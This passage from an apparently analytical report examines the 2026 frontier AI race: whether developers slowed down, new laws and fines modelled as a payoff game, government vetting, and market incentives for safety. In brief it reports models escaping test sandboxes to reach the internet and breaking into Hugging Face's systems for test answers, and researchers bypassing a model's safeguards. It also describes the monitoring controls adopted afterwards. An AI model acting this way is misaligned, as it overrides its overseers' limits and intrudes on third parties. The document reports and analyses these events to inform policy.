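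The scores don't show a slowdown either. The best public score on the Epoch index rose from 162.5 in mid-August to 174 by November. The two scores are not strictly comparable, and part of the rise came from models released before Amodei's essay. Still, three months at the average pace would have added only 3 or 4 points. Two months after its chief executive called for slower progress, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research.

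None of this rules out a slowdown in work that outsiders cannot see. Even a large change in pace would not have shown in the scores by early December, only ten weeks after the accord. If the accord had halved the frontier's average pace on the day it was signed, the best score by then would have been about 1.3 points lower than otherwise, which is within the margin of error for a single model.

Models also take time to reach the public. If a model had been ready for internal use on the day of Amodei's essay and had taken 15 weeks to reach the public, as Mythos Preview did, a version of it would have come out on 26 December. Mythos Preview was unusually slow, but developers had probably begun training many of the autumn's models before the essay. A decision in September to train more slowly would show up mainly in 2027.

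These ten weeks therefore do little to show which theory is right. Carrying on after a call for restraint is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, a low hazard or Gan's contest for the prize, but also with a coordination game in which the companies cannot yet check on each other. The record is mild evidence against the view that the leaders already see enough danger to slow down for a long time without a deal. So is Amodei's proposal, which promised evaluators unilaterally but left limits on speed to joint action.

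Better evidence would be a developer keeping a finished model off the market for months while a rival sold an equivalent one. It would also help if OpenAI disclosed when it restarted the largest run it had put on hold and what evidence persuaded it to do so.

### Did the summer's incidents slow the race?

Tan predicted that a serious but survivable AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. The incidents of summer 2026 were much smaller than that. In July OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, exploited weaknesses in their test environment to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic reported three cases in which its models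 got into real systems because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and later a fourth. In the UK institute's separate case, testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Meta also disclosed an incident.

The companies responded quickly. OpenAI disabled the prototype, isolated its riskier work from the internet and added a system that alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI also began requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and restricted Astra's most powerful cyber functions at release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

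Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate its tests and monitor them in real time. The UK's AISI also changed the security of its own tests, according to an update it published on 1 October.

Tan's prediction about speed held up. The known interruptions lasted weeks, both companies released stronger models in September, and frontier capabilities kept advancing. But the incidents did lead to more precautions, some of which slow research permanently. Tan's model explains little about these precautions, because it takes the chance that a system is safe as given and covers only who deploys first.

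Han and colleagues' model, in which more developers take care when setbacks are likely enough, fits the response better. OpenAI and Anthropic had to investigate, apologise for their models or explain them to the public, and rebuild their testing. A rival that had avoided such an incident would have had to do none of this. If the companies learned that such setbacks were more likely than they had assumed, each would have a reason to be more careful, even in a close race.

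Earlier warnings seem to have had less effect than the incidents. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring did not previously cover all training with tools. If the report is accurate, the company could have foreseen the danger and taken some of these precautions before the incidents.

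Tan proposed two remedies, extra liability for the leader and a shared prize. The White House accord included neither, so the companies had as much to gain from being first in October as they had in June.

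## Do laws and customers explain safety effort that the models did not predict?

Most race models treat safety only as a cost and leave out regulators, so a developer that cuts precautions never pays a fine or loses a lawsuit. Few include customers who might object. By the end of 2026, the European Union and California had laws on frontier AI, the American government had intervened in several releases, and businesses were using AI for work in which errors cost them money. Any of these might explain why developers kept precautions that the models predict they would drop in a close race.

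### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to send regulators a safety report on each new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

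California's SB 53 is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases (ZwillGen, also a law firm). A large developer can be penalized for breaking its own published framework (California Legislature analysis).

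New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators narrow it, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main duties in both states now fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

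| Rule | In effect from | Largest fine | What developers did beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Twelve had published frameworks by February 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The same twelve frameworks; most leading developers published system cards, some of them late |
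| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | SB 53 already required much of the same |

Developers therefore adopted the main precautions before any of these laws required them, but the expectation of laws may still have influenced them. The AI Act passed in 2024, and California's legislature approved the stricter bill the same year, so companies could see that rules were coming. A company that writes its own framework early may also influence what legislators later require.

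The summer's incidents happened after SB 53 took effect, and some may have counted as critical safety incidents under the law. But California publishes only anonymous, combined summaries of incidents, so OpenAI and Anthropic revealed more by describing what their models had done than the state would have.

### Can a fine change the choice?

In the two-company example at the start, a company earned more by being hasty, whatever its rival did. Now suppose a hasty company may have to pay a fine. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, and the table shows what a company then earns.

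| Expected fine | Careful, against a careful rival | Hasty, against a careful rival | Careful, against a hasty rival | Hasty, against a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

An expected fine below 1 does not change what a company should do. Between 1 and 3, the trap becomes a coordination game, in which a company should be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be. Above 3, a company does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

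If each point is worth $1 billion, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is a thousandth of a point. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every half hour in the first half of 2026. New York's original fines would also have been too small. But the European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, which would be enough to create a coordination game if the chance of paying it were above two-thirds.

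Small fines can still enforce duties that take a developer very little effort, such as publishing a system card on time. SB 53 might therefore explain prompt publication, even though it can't explain a paused training run. Google and xAI would be the best test of this, because both were late publishing model cards in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic usually published theirs promptly without the law.

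SB 53 could also discourage ambitious promises, since a developer that promises less has fewer ways to break its framework. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But the company gave other reasons, and Zhu found that weakenings made up a slightly smaller share of changes after January 2026 than before.

### How did voluntary vetting become something like licensing?

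President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

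Within two weeks the government took the much stronger step of imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Fable 5 had been on general sale for only a few days. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that Anthropic shut everyone out because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

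The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform blocked cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the shutdown did little to reduce the danger.

According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations on 26 June under government pressure, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said the process should not become the long-term default. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, reports that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations the same day.

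The government finished its review framework on 3 August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which might help to explain the UK institute's loss of access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the system is voluntary in name only. That description fits June well, but it is harder to judge how much choice developers have had since August because the terms are secret.

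Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed, and the Center for American Progress traces the government's involvement to that announcement. But OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 after government pressure, so its decision is not evidence that a company in a close race will hold back on its own.

Losing a product is also a much greater threat than a state fine. In the two-company example, a hasty company facing a careful rival would do better to be careful if the government blocked hasty systems more than one time in six. But this works only if careful systems are less likely to be blocked, because blocking both kinds equally often reduces the payoffs from care and haste in the same proportion, and haste remains the better choice. Published standards would help, because developers would know which precautions protect them.

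The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system also has gaps if a major developer declines to take part. An order against one company can send its customers to a rival, whereas a common rule would restrict both companies.

The signatories of September's White House accord have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

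### When does safety pay?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) drops the assumption that safety is purely a cost. In the paper, one provider, such as a frontier developer, supplies a language model to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

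The game has four steps. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much further training to do with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In a simple case, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + √*n*),

where *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The square root reflects the fact that the provider's data is less relevant to the agency's work. The number *b* measures how much accidents cost, and *a* covers everything else.

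An agency adds data until the next item costs more than it saves. Competition gives it another reason to add data, because lower costs let it take business from the other agencies. Its gain from taking that business is their loss, so the agencies together invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1), each aims for a safety level 53% higher than the level most profitable for the industry.

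But adding competitors can make each product less safe, because each agency then makes fewer sales and gains less from reducing the cost of a sale. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety level each aims for by about 17%. Tsoy's claim that competition raises investment mainly means that investment is higher than would be best for the industry's profit.

The provider's safety training helps all the agencies at once, and the provider can charge more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies. If the provider gets half the gain from each negotiation and charges a subscription, and the agencies also do some training of their own, it does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies then make up the whole difference, so customers get an equally safe chatbot, but five agencies have each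 paid for work that the provider could have done once. If the agencies do no training, nobody makes up for what the provider leaves out.

Tsoy finds that a minimum standard raises investment in safety only if it is stricter than what the market already does, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Larger fines for accidents also raise investment but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both investment and profits at public expense. These results assume perfect enforcement, and enforcement in 2026 is far from perfect.

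The model has only one provider in its main version, so it can't show whether OpenAI would do less safety work because Anthropic was close behind. It also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can train its chatbot to describe refunds correctly, but it has little reason to stop the underlying model from helping a stranger make a weapon, so that work falls to the provider.

### Do customers, courts and insurers reward care?

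A customer may bear only a tiny share of the losses that a precaution prevents. Suppose a precaution costs each of 100,000 business customers $1,000 a year in refused or slower work. If it saves each of them $5,000 in errors, they will pay for it. If it instead removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion, it is worth $1 billion a year and costs $100 million. But the benefit is about 12 cents for each of the world's eight billion people, so few customers would choose the safer model for that reason.

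Customers give developers a good reason to reduce cheating, false answers and accidental deletions by their models. But customers may resent safeguards against biological or cyber weapons, which sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth and high safety grades are consistent with the idea that customers will pay for safety, but they may have chosen Anthropic for its models' programming skills.

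Lawsuits show a similar pattern. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The business using the chatbot paid, as in Tsoy's model. Developers can also be sued directly. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced the decision, although OpenAI also faced pressure from the press and regulators.

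American negligence law could also limit a race to the bottom. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a three-day test merely by showing that its rivals also tested for three days. They argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight for this reason, but their evidence comes mostly from other industries.

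Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion risks causing $1 trillion of damage, at least 90% of the potential loss falls on others. The United States caps nuclear operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry, which helps victims get paid quickly but leaves any larger loss uncovered.

Insurers could reward careful developers with lower premiums. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that insurers, courts and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk. But in 2025 some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. An exclusion gives companies a reason to avoid accidents, because they would have to pay for them, but it doesn't lower premiums for careful companies.

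### A race to the top, or rules that burden rivals?

Anthropic argues that a developer can start a race to the top by showing that precautions are practical and commercially successful, so that rivals feel pressure to match them. The best evidence for this is that other developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

But rivals mostly copied precautions that required little sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which would have required much more. A race to the top therefore seems plausible for documents, filters and reliability, where customers or regulators notice improvements, but much less plausible for long delays.

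Critics suspect commercial motives behind developers' interest in safety rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models eroded their commercial advantage.

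The federal framework gives this argument some support. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies had read the secret rules by September, while the government had largely left out open-source developers. The large companies could therefore prepare for the tests.

The state laws fit the argument less well, because their $500 million revenue threshold spares small developers most of the burden. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue at a company just above the threshold and 0.02% at one with revenue of $50 billion. The rules may therefore favour the largest developers over medium-sized ones, but they hardly keep start-ups out. The June export controls fit the argument even less well, because they took away Anthropic's best products.
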